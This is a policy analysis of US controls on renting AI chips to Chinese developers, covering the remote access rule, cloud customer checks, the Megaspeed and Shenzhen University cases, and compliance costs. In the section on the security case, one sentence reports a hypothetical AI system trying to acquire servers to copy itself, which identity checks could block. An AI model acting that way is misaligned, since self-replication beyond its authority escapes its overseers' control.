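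The limit is therefore far below what a leading developer uses, but it still allows serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A developer with 760 H100s could do that much computing in about five months. V3 was impressive when it was released, but two years later it is an old model. The rule should cover almost any Chinese developer that trains a competitive new model abroad. It should also cover companies that need many chips to run a popular chatbot, because the limit applies to both training and using models. A university group or a start-up that adapts existing models on a few dozen chips would stay well below it.

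TPP measures capacity and has no time element, so the length of a rental does not seem to matter. On that reading, a Chinese company would exceed the limit if it rented 800 H100s for a weekend but not if it rented 700 for ten years. This makes the limit easy to check, since a data center operator knows how many chips it has assigned to each customer, but it also makes the limit a poor guide to what the customer can build.

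An obvious way around the limit is to rent 700 chips in each of several places. The rule partly deals with this by adding together the compute in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The extra 200 chips would still count if Selat supplied them from a second site that worked as one system with the first, but apparently not if Selat used an isolated site or the developer rented them from an unconnected company. A single training run is hard to divide in this way, but answering users' questions is much easier because each question can go to a different site.

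The rule's introduction is also unclear about whose chips count toward the total. It refers in one place to compute for "companies" with headquarters in the listed countries and in another to compute for "an entity" there. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building. Each is far below the limit, but together they have 15.8 million TPP. A cautious data center operator would add them up, and might then turn away the eighth start-up because of the chips rented by the first seven.

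Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping compute for customers from the listed countries separate from compute for other customers. Operators would first have to establish each customer's ultimate parent, so American and European developers would also have to answer questions about ownership, even though the license requirement isn't aimed at them.

### Licenses, deadlines and older contracts

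BIS will review license applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. The government makes the final decision, but a data center first has to decide whether applying is worth the trouble, and it could drop the customer instead.

Data centers that were already supplying more than the limit when the rule came out must obtain a license within 90 days to continue doing so. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the deadline as February 17, 2027. An operator could apply on the first day and still have no answer in time, because the export regulations allow the government up to 90 days to resolve an ordinary application, and the clock can stop while it waits for more information. Shipments already on their way on November 19 have until December 21, 2026 to arrive, subject to conditions.

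An operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". The wording is vague for a rule about existing contracts, but it suggests that BIS might cut off the operator's supply of new chips, which could hurt a growing data center company more than a fine.

The legal status of services that began before November 2026 is in dispute. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The disagreement is probably about what it means to export a chip "for" someone. BIS states in the rule that companies already needed a license to export advanced chips for entities with a Chinese parent. If that includes chips that a Malaysian company buys to rent to a Chinese company, some existing data centers may contain chips that were exported without a required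 license.

Data center owners can reasonably reply that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was outside the regulations, and that companies could fairly rely on that advice. If the rentals were already illegal, it is also hard to see why the government needed a new rule to cover them, or why it gave existing services 90 days to get a license. But BIS never advised that a company could buy chips abroad for a Chinese customer that could not lawfully buy them itself. An operator that built a data center to one Chinese company's order has a weaker case than one that sold spare capacity to any customer who applied.

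### Effects on Chinese developers

The best evidence so far comes from anonymous industry sources. Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. According to The Business Times, it expects that interval to at least double if it can no longer use any chips abroad. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. One of the newspaper's sources said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

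These reports make it plausible that the rule will slow Chinese developers, but they don't show by how much. Moonshot's estimate assumes that it loses all its overseas compute, but the rule still allows smaller rentals, and larger ones with a license. Z.AI was already late because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Z.AI may also be able to make up for some of the lost compute with better designs. In late November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said the model matched others with two to three trillion.

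Chinese developers also have chips in China, which a rule on foreign data centers doesn't cover. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be enough to power roughly a million H100s. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move more of their training to China and run finished models abroad. That would fit how the threshold works, because users' questions are easier to spread over several small, unconnected sites than a training run is.

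The rule seems to have affected data center companies almost immediately. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The Business Times reported that some Asian data center operators had started to approach American customers to replace Chinese ones. An index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% in a few weeks, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, though the rule may not explain the whole fall. If Chinese customers leave many chips unused in Asia, American and European developers will have more places to rent, and an integrated provider at home will have less power over them.

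### Proposals in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would expand BIS's authority to regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. The bill had not become law by December 4, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation.

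The November rule makes the act less urgent but not redundant. The act would let BIS regulate the rental itself without having to treat a new customer as a transfer of the chips. BIS could probably also cover data centers in the United States, because items located there are already subject to the export regulations. It would still have to write the rules and choose a threshold. If BIS extended the November rule's approach to American data centers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have to apply the ownership checks to the chips they rent out at home as well as those abroad.

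In early December 2026 Congress was also considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defense bill.

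## The security case for customer checks and the enforcement record

Supporters of customer checks argued for them well before the remote access rule, and many want to do more than keep chips from Chinese companies. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that the US government should also find out who was training the most powerful models in the United States. Two later cases give some idea of how such checks might perform. In one, a Chinese university rented Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. In the other, a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed recorded agreements worth billions of dollars with an Alibaba subsidiary.

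### Renting compared with selling

A cloud provider can cut off access to the chips it rents out, but an exporter can't recall chips it has shipped. Egan and Heim add that a few exported chips may be harmless on their own, but someone can combine them with others into a large cluster without the US government knowing. With rentals, a government could let a company use 100 chips but not 10,000, and change the limit the next year.

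For this reason Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access to American clouds. They expected a ban to drive customers away from American providers and push China toward its own chips and data centers, where the United States would see much less. They preferred to keep foreign developers dependent on American hardware and software. This requires the US government to let Chinese companies rent compute that it won't let them buy, which is hard to defend in Congress.

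Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a high threshold, which they suggested setting initially at the amount of compute used to train a leading 2023 model such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Outside estimates put that at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 6,500 H100s running for three months at 40% of full speed. The provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached the threshold before passing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a leading developer or about as much.

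A customer above the threshold would have to show who owns and runs it, describe in general terms what it would use the compute for, and identify anyone it sublets to. The provider would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Possible warning signs include strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for much more compute than leading models normally need. Egan and Heim also wanted the government to be able to order a provider to pause or end a customer's service. The US government's Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. Companies on the list would also need a license for compute above the threshold.

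Inside the United States, the government could use the same records to spot a sudden jump in AI capabilities or to help check whether developers were keeping their safety promises. Egan and Heim also mention an AI system that tries to acquire servers to copy itself. An identity check could stop it, because the customer would have to be a real person or company.

A threshold at GPT-4's level is now too high, since it would have missed DeepSeek's V3 and R1. By the same arithmetic, V3 took around 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. R1, which alarmed Washington in January 2025, was V3 with some further training. Egan and Heim did expect training to become more efficient, and asked the government to review the threshold regularly. But a lower threshold covers more customers, which weakens their claim that the scheme would burden hardly anyone.

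### What a provider can see without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud providers four roles in AI regulation. Providers would secure the data centers where developers keep their models, record how much compute each customer uses, verify what customers tell them, and enforce the rules by limiting or ending access. The paper compares providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people.

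A provider could enforce the rules without cutting a customer off completely, by slowing its service or blocking certain jobs until the customer proved it had the necessary approvals. A provider could also use these measures to partially foreclose a rival. Heim and colleagues keep enforcement separate from verification, so a provider that finds a violation could report it and leave the punishment to the government.

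Verification depends on what a provider can observe. The paper sorts the information into five kinds:

| Information | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | How reliable is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, login times | Yes | Customers can falsify much of it |
| Billing records | Type of chip, number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible to falsify |
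| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Fairly good, because disguising a job would probably slow it down |
| Measurements inside a machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Fairly good, for the same reason |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | No | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

A provider would first check its billing records to see whether a large training run was possible. In 2024, an order for tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them was already a strong hint of one.

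The measurements can help the provider work out what kind of job is running without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep its chips about equally busy throughout, produce regular patterns of traffic between machines, and exchange little data with the internet. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips and declares that it is running a shopping assistant for Brazil. If the cluster uses as much power at four in the morning as at noon, and almost no traffic leaves it, the provider has good reason to ask what the chips are really doing.

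The paper rates this kind of classification as "likely feasible" for large training runs and for large services that answer users' questions. Estimating the compute used is also feasible, but a provider can't currently confirm which model a customer is running or what data it was trained on without looking inside the customer's workload. Heim and colleagues base these judgments partly on public policies and interviews with providers. Interviews can show that a provider collects a measurement, but not how often a classifier built on it would be wrong.

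Since 2024, developers have also begun putting much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones. Making those attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users' questions, so a signature based on older training runs probably works less well on newer ones. Providers would have to keep testing it.

The remote access rule requires much less than this, because a provider can apply its chip limit using billing records alone. The provider's main concern is the first row of the table, because the rule depends on who the customer is, and customer details are the easiest information to falsify.

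### Customer checks as part of cloud regulation

Other supporters start from the structure of the cloud market. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes a plan for Congress that covers both competition and national security. Vanderbilt Law School, where Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at a research group, highlights two security risks that the plan addresses. The first is that many parts of the economy depend on the same three cloud providers, and the second is that cloud infrastructure has become critical to U.S.-China competition over AI.

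*Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, a shorter essay by Ramzanali in *Issues*, puts Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. It proposes that Congress make the three companies sell their cloud businesses, bar cloud providers from discriminating between customers, make it easier to switch providers, limit foreign ownership, require customer checks and designate the cloud as critical infrastructure.

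Ramzanali thinks each measure would be useful on its own, though they would work best together. The combination matters a great deal for customer checks, because the companies checking AI developers would no longer compete with them if Amazon, Microsoft and Google had sold their clouds. If Congress adopted only the checks, these three providers, the largest, would take on the new duties while keeping their AI businesses.

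In Issues' *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied in support of customer checks. The fellow argues that providers' informal knowledge of their largest customers can't replace a duty to verify that information and report it to the government. The Remote Access Security Act would also depend on such checks, because a provider can't refuse a prohibited customer it hasn't identified. The reply doesn't discuss breaking up the cloud companies, which would remove the conflict of interest. The fellow notes that the Trump and Biden administrations both proposed customer checks, so the checks seem to have much better political prospects than a breakup.

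### Shenzhen University and Amazon

The fellow's main example is Shenzhen University, a public university in southern China. Citing procurement documents, Reuters reported in August 2024 that the university had used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through the cloud provider Amazon Web Services. US export rules kept the university from buying either chip directly.

The university bought the service through an intermediary for 200,000 yuan, or about $28,000. If each chip cost $5 an hour, that would pay for about 33 chips for a week. At 40% of full speed, they would perform 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/2,500 of the threshold that Egan and Heim suggested.

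A high threshold would not have covered this rental, which makes it an awkward example for supporters of one. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, someone would have had to record the university's name, because the identity checks had no minimum size and extended to foreign resellers. But that proposal would not have required Amazon to refuse the university, and the remote access rule would not cover a rental this small.

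Amazon probably didn't break any export rule, since BIS had advised for years that the regulations didn't cover renting out computing power. Nobody had skipped a check that the law required. The case supports a narrower claim, that the US government had no routine way to learn about such customers and that reporters learned about them first.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud provider, so under a KYC rule it would carry out the customer checks itself. The company took its present name in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that it won Nvidia's approval as a partner within four days of its founding and later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia (*Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer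 of Nvidia* (2026).

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published an unusually detailed timeline of the Megaspeed investigation in a joint statement on November 16. According to the timeline, Commerce opened the case in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore's police announced their own investigation in October 2025.

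A New York Times report a week before the statement was less flattering. According to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce agents in August 2025, and some officials thought this breached procedure and could taint the case. A senior official told the agents to follow standard procedure, but the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work. The joint statement criticizes inaccurate reporting without identifying the errors. In both accounts the Justice Department took over, and they differ mostly in the reason they imply.

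The best evidence about Megaspeed's customers comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed. The records list $13.3 billion in agreements and transactions from 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). That total overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping entries. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether Megaspeed had any licenses it needed.

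The records repeatedly list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for computing equipment, under an agreement that runs to March 2028. Megaspeed therefore seems to have known who its customer was. An identity check would have added little unless Megaspeed also had to report Apex or turn it away.

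In the records, Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed subsidiary that operated chips for Alibaba in Johor, listed an order for 2,362 servers with H100 chips at $578 million. The price of about $245,000 per server suggests that each had the usual eight chips, for a total of nearly 19,000 H100s. That is about 25 times the number that one Chinese company can now rent without triggering the license requirement.

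Another entry, dated July 2025, records an $804 million order for Nvidia equipment from Aivres, a California server maker with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month earlier. Aivres may never have delivered the equipment, but the entry suggests that a customer refused by one supplier can order the same chips from another, and that suppliers need some way to learn of each other's refusals.

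### Penalties so far

Revell (2026) reports in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* that BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026. The listing covers seven companies, among them Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's parent company and Apex, so it affects the customer as well as the provider. Anyone supplying them with items covered by US export regulations needs a license, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. That could hurt a company that rents out Nvidia chips more than a large fine would.

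BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not find that they had done so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It did not have to prove a violation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia faced charges as of November 11, and the joint statement five days later announced none. Published accounts of the Shenzhen case mention no penalty for Amazon.

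The joint statement presents a stronger record on smuggling, with charges against 17 defendants in six investigations. Those cases are about moving chips, whereas a cloud KYC rule covers how they are used. The departments also said that monetary penalties across export control cases had risen to 18 times the level under President Biden, but they gave no figure for cloud services.

It's too early to expect penalties under the remote access rule, which took effect only in November. Egan and Heim wanted regulators to impose serious penalties early, to keep cloud companies from ignoring their duties the way banks did before the Bank of Boston was fined.

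Pressure from private lenders may work faster than government action. Lenders now write chip-control terms into data-center loans, which gives operators another reason to check their customers. Lenders have an interest in these terms because a data center that loses its supply of chips may struggle to repay. Megaspeed's $897 million agreement for space in a YTL data center called for a $300 million bank guarantee.

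### Privacy

The broadest objection is that customer checks would let the government watch what people do with rented computers. The fellow replies in Issues that the government would learn who the customers are but not see their data. Banks similarly verify customers and report suspicious activity without, in the fellow's view, putting everyone's finances under surveillance.

The distinction between identity and content is sound, but the bank comparison is less reassuring than the fellow suggests. Critics of the Bank Secrecy Act call it surveillance, and banks report a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong. A cloud scheme could expand in the same way. A list of customers reveals little about what each one is doing, but adding their monthly compute, the dates of their training runs and the purpose of each project would reveal quite a lot.

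Heim and colleagues try to limit this by giving the government different information for different purposes. Officials who study trends in AI would receive anonymous totals. Providers would keep the detailed records and hand them over only when a law, a warrant or a suspected violation required it. Low-risk customers might face occasional checks, and riskier ones continuous monitoring. This design seems reasonable, but it depends on rules that specify exactly when an official may ask for more.

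Developers have a more commercial worry, that customer checks could expose proprietary information. Egan and Heim warn that the industry would strongly resist any rule that did this, and they recall the 2016 dispute in which the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock an iPhone. Relying on billing details keeps a developer's code private, but a provider could still infer some things about it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some technical measurements could reveal details of a customer's data, and an integrated provider that collected them would have commercial uses for what it learned.

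Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove a particular fact about a job, such as the type of data they trained on, without revealing anything else. Providers can't yet offer this for the detailed checks that regulators might want, so for now regulators must either know less or see more of a customer's work than the customer would like.

Foreign customers can also switch to non-American providers. A company in Germany may not want its supplier to report its plans to the US government, whatever the privacy rules are. Egan and Heim accept that if the United States acts alone, customers who care most about privacy may move to clouds with lighter rules. American providers would then lose business, and the US government would no longer get information about those customers.

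### Hidden owners and resellers

An ownership check can fail if the real owner holds the company through other companies. Even a company's managers can be hard to identify, as Megaspeed shows. Its filings list two officers, who are also the officers of its parent company, Swiftdata. According to press reports cited by AsiaOne, Alice Huang stepped down as managing director in November 2023, but the joint statement calls Huang the chief executive at the time of the inspection in June 2025. A supplier that relied on the list of officers would have missed Huang, whom the US government considered to be in charge.

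Egan and Heim hoped a new US register would help, because companies would have to tell FinCEN who ultimately owned them. But in March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. Providers can still ask their customers for the same information, but they can no longer expect to check many of the answers against a government record.

Their better reply is that few companies rent thousands of chips, so a provider can spend weeks checking each one. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to high-risk customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Egan and Heim would add spot checks by government investigators.

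Public documents can be useful to a determined investigator. In *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, Cheong and Liang (2026) reported on the financing link between the two companies and on seven subsidiaries that Megaspeed's 2024 accounts listed in five overseas markets. A cloud provider with a legal department and a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars could do at least as much research, but it may not want to, because it might lose the contract over what it finds.

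Resale is harder to deal with because each company in the chain may have checked only the next one, as in the Johor case. Megaspeed's records also include about $300 million in cloud agreements between its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. These agreements may be routine accounting, but they add another layer for an outsider to trace.

Supporters answer that a rule can make providers identify the customers behind intermediaries, and the remote access rule does this by covering indirect access. This works as long as every intermediary answers honestly. If one does not, the data center's owner can still see how many chips are running and how they are connected. The owner can refuse to supply a very large order until the buyer says who is behind it, though this will sometimes mean refusing an honest reseller that wants to protect its customer list.

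### Compute outside the scheme

A KYC rule for cloud providers doesn't apply to companies that use only their own chips. In the United States, these include some of the developers most able to build dangerous models. Egan and Heim suggested that large companies should eventually keep similar records of their internal use, and Heim and colleagues would not let a developer escape the rules by describing a rental as internal. Unless the rules cover internal use, a scheme meant to monitor the most advanced AI would monitor rival developers that rent compute more closely than integrated providers that train models on their own chips.

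A cloud rule also cannot stop chip smuggling. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center, and SemiAnalysis' estimate of restricted chips in China would put the total far above anything Megaspeed recorded. A strict cloud rule could even make smuggling more attractive. The reply is that a government can both regulate cloud access and act against smuggling, and that smugglers bear costs and risks that a company renting from an ordinary cloud provider does not.

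Foreign clouds are a third gap. When Egan and Heim wrote, the world had somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centers large enough to support a big training run, and American companies owned most of them. The United States can influence many of the others through its control of chip supplies, but it needs help from host governments. Singapore has told companies that it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Yet its officials joined the inspection of Megaspeed and its police opened a case under Singapore's own laws, so cooperation is possible even without matching rules.

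Some dangerous models need so little compute that no sensible threshold would catch them. Egan and Heim give the example of specialized models that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and they leave those to other safeguards. That is reasonable for a scheme aimed at the largest models, but it means supporters shouldn't present customer checks as a general defense against AI misuse.

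### How to tell whether the checks work

The number of reports that providers file would be a poor measure, because providers that fear a penalty can protect themselves by reporting every doubtful customer. Those reports may give the government very little useful information.

Knowing who discovers the violations would be more useful. Reuters found the Shenzhen deal, and the Commerce Department says its own monitoring led it to Megaspeed. Neither case started with a cloud provider reporting a customer. If customer checks work, providers should begin to find some of these cases first, and investigators should find that the provider had the right name on file.

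Regulators could also test the checks directly by submitting applications from invented companies with known problems and counting how many the providers accepted. To test the technical measurements, a provider could run known training jobs and chatbot services and publish how often its classifier confused the two.

How often a check wrongly flags honest customers matters as much as how often it catches prohibited ones. Suppose 2,000 companies rent enough chips to face a full check, and ten of them are hiding a prohibited owner. A check that catches 80% of those ten and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag eight prohibited customers and about 40 honest ones. Five out of six flagged customers would be innocent, so a provider that refused them all would harm legitimate developers more than one might expect from a 2% error rate.

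Finally, a successful check should reduce the total compute that prohibited customers can get. If a refused company rents the same chips elsewhere a week later, the provider has followed the rule without improving security. Delays like those Moonshot and Z.AI expect would be better evidence that checks work, if analysts can separate the effect of the cloud rule from the effects of chip shortages and other controls. The government could learn more by tracking what happens to refused customers over the following year, including those who later turn out to have been honest.

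## Compliance costs, exemptions and which cloud providers gain

Checking customers costs money, and a large cloud provider can spread that cost over more customers than a small one can. Small providers made this argument when the Commerce Department asked for comments on its January 2024 proposal. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024) reports 522 submissions, some of which warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers.

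A rule can also favor some companies by exempting them. For companies that rent out AI chips, the exemptions probably matter more than the paperwork.

### The industry objection

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized companies, including cloud providers, web hosts and domain registries, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal. One member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a customer identification program. Many of these companies ask new customers for little more than billing details. They would have to hire an identity-checking firm, rebuild their sign-up process and store sensitive documents securely for years.

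The coalition also argued that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so American customers would have to prove who they are too. It thought the definition of IaaS was vague enough to cover blogging platforms and file storage. A small company, unlike a large one, can't pay lawyers to work out what such a rule means, so it has to guess, and the penalties encourage it to guess cautiously.

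The coalition feared that resellers would have to share their valuable customer lists with the companies that supply their capacity. A supplier that also sells directly to the public could then approach those customers itself.

An integrated provider would also find the report on AI training easier to handle. The coalition pointed out that ordinary cloud companies lack staff who can judge whether a customer's model meets Commerce's technical conditions. Google and Microsoft employ many people with that expertise.

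The largest cloud providers also raised concerns about the proposal. Amazon Web Services warned that it could end up "driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). Microsoft and Google Cloud had also criticized the underlying executive order (Inside Cybersecurity, *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse*).

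This makes it unlikely that the big cloud providers wanted the proposal in order to hurt small ones. They could still have gained market share from it, because a rule that costs a large company money can cost its smaller competitors proportionally more.

The warning that customers will move to foreign providers is much stronger against the 2024 proposal than against the remote access rule. The proposal applied to American providers, so a customer could avoid it by moving to a French one. The remote access rule depends on which chips a provider uses, so a Chinese developer that moves from an American cloud in Singapore to a Malaysian one with Nvidia chips faces the same limit. To avoid it, the developer would have to find a provider that breaks the rule or uses chips the rule doesn't cover.

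### The cost of checking one customer

Commerce published its cost estimates with the proposal in the Federal Register (2024). It expected an employee to spend 20 minutes collecting and verifying a customer's details, at a cost of $39. Most of the other costs don't depend on the number of customers. On Commerce's lowest assumptions, a provider would spend:

- $1,806 once to read and understand the rule
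- $9,440 once to write its customer identification program
- $4,872 a year to update the program
- $1,729 a year to certify it to the government

Spread over ten years at Commerce's 7% discount rate, the two one-time costs come to about $1,500 a year. The provider therefore pays about $8,100 a year before it checks anyone, and with *n* new customers a year to check, the cost of each is

$8,100 ÷ *n* + $39.

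Commerce assumed that a provider would have between 100 and 1,000 such customers a year. The last column below adds a hypothetical large provider with 100,000, and the second row uses the coalition's figure of $1 million for writing the program instead of Commerce's $9,440.

| Cost per new customer | 100 customers a year | 1,000 customers a year | 100,000 customers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's lowest estimate | $120 | $47 | $39 |
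| With $1 million to set up the program | $1,440 | $180 | $40 |

The table somewhat misrepresents both the small and the large provider's case. One coalition member supplied the $1 million figure, and no one else seems to have checked it. A large cloud would also need a more complicated program, but even a $20 million setup would come to only about $66 per customer. Under Commerce's highest assumptions, which include three updates a year and supervision of foreign resellers, a provider with 1,000 new customers would pay about $97 for each.

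The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce didn't know how many companies the rule would affect. It counted about 25 core providers, and reached its upper figure of 1,837 companies by adding every US telecommunications reseller, although it thought most of them didn't resell cloud services. The lower cost estimate looks far too low, because Commerce assumed that each core provider would open only 100 new accounts a year, even though it described the market as dominated by four large companies.

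The 20-minute estimate is also disputed. The coalition cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks. Banks in the survey reported spending $500 to $4,500, and 31 to 210 days, on a single customer review, but the reviews probably concerned complicated corporate clients. The US Treasury estimates that collecting a customer's identification takes a bank two minutes per new account, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). Both estimates could be about right, since a student with a passport takes minutes to check and a developer owned through three holding companies could take weeks.

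The burden of a customer check depends more on how much the customer pays than on the exact cost of the check. If a web host charges $10 a month, a $120 check equals the customer's first year of payments. A developer that rents 1,000 chips at $5 an hour each pays about $44 million a year, and a $4,500 review would be about 0.01% of that. The cost objection is therefore serious for companies that rent small servers to thousands of people, but weak for those that rent AI chips to a few large developers.

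Commerce considered excluding small providers but decided against it because hackers could use them to attack everyone else. That reasoning makes sense for a rule about hacking, since hackers often need only small servers, but less sense for large AI training runs, which a small web host couldn't support. BSA, a software trade group, suggested that Commerce consider implementing the two executive orders separately because they had different goals. Commerce could then have set a high compute threshold for the AI checks without giving hackers a way around the identity checks.

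### Market concentration under privacy and banking rules

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is a useful comparison. Many websites use outside vendors for services such as advertising and audience measurement, and the GDPR could make the websites liable for how those vendors handled personal data.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. One week afterwards, websites were using 15% fewer vendors for EU visitors, and they were more likely to drop smaller vendors. Relative concentration among vendors, measured by a standard index of market shares, rose by 17%. Much of the increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook.

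The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. A developer with a three-year compute contract can't switch providers as easily as a website can remove or restore a vendor's code, so any effect on the cloud market would probably appear and fade more slowly.

In a 2022 study, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. They found that vendors generally lost business after the GDPR, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share. A similar effect would explain how Amazon and Microsoft could sincerely oppose customer checks and still gain an advantage over smaller clouds.

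Banking gives better evidence on costs. *Scale Matters* (Dahl, Meyer and Neely, 2016) uses a survey of American community banks to compare their spending on regulatory compliance of all kinds. This spending made up 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and 2.9% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the costs of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act alone at 11 banks. They were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

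These figures support the claim that compliance burdens small companies more, but they don't show how many banks closed or merged as a result. They are also the banks' own estimates, from a sample of only 11. A similar difference of one to six percentage points among cloud providers could hurt a web host with thin profits, but chip and electricity prices would probably matter more to a neocloud.

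### Exemptions in the 2024 proposal

The January 2024 proposal would exempt providers from the identity checks if Commerce approved their programs for preventing abuse. Large providers would have a head start, since many already employ security teams and use software to spot unusual account activity. A small provider might have to build such a program from nothing, with no guarantee that Commerce would approve it.

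The Institute for Security and Technology (2024), a think tank, preferred this route over identity checks but wanted Commerce to specify the minimum contents of a program, give providers time to build one and add a fair procedure for revoking an exemption. Revocation is a particular risk for a small provider, which would suddenly need the customer identification program it had been excused from writing. The proposed consortium could help small providers by letting them share data and some of the work.

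BSA also asked Commerce to explicitly exclude cloud platforms and finished software, which would limit the rule to rentals of basic computing resources. This would also favor companies that sell a wide range of services, because they could move some customers from bare servers to an exempt platform, while a small host that rents out only servers couldn't.

### An American cloud and a Malaysian neocloud

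The remote access rule contains a more valuable exemption. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent don't need the license the rule requires for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

Suppose Granite Cloud, the invented American provider from the earlier example, and Selat Compute, the invented data center company in Johor, each order 2,000 B200 chips on March 1. They use the same server maker and plan to install the chips in neighboring buildings.

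The server maker first has to find out whether either company will supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. Neither plans to, so section 744.24 doesn't require a license for either order.

Under the country requirement, the server maker can ship Granite's chips immediately and report the sale, but it has to apply for a license to ship Selat's. If BIS takes the full 90 days, it will answer on May 30, and it could refuse.

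At $5 an hour each, 2,000 chips would earn $21.6 million in those 90 days. Selat's actual loss would be smaller, because it saves on electricity and may not have paid for the chips yet. But even a tenth of that amount would be more than twice the coalition's $1 million estimate for setting up a customer identification program. Unlike Granite, Selat also can't promise its customers a firm start date.

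The exemption makes it easier for Granite to get chips, but once the chips are running, the two companies have the same duties. Both must look for Chinese owners behind their customers and get a license before they supply a Chinese company with more than the limit.

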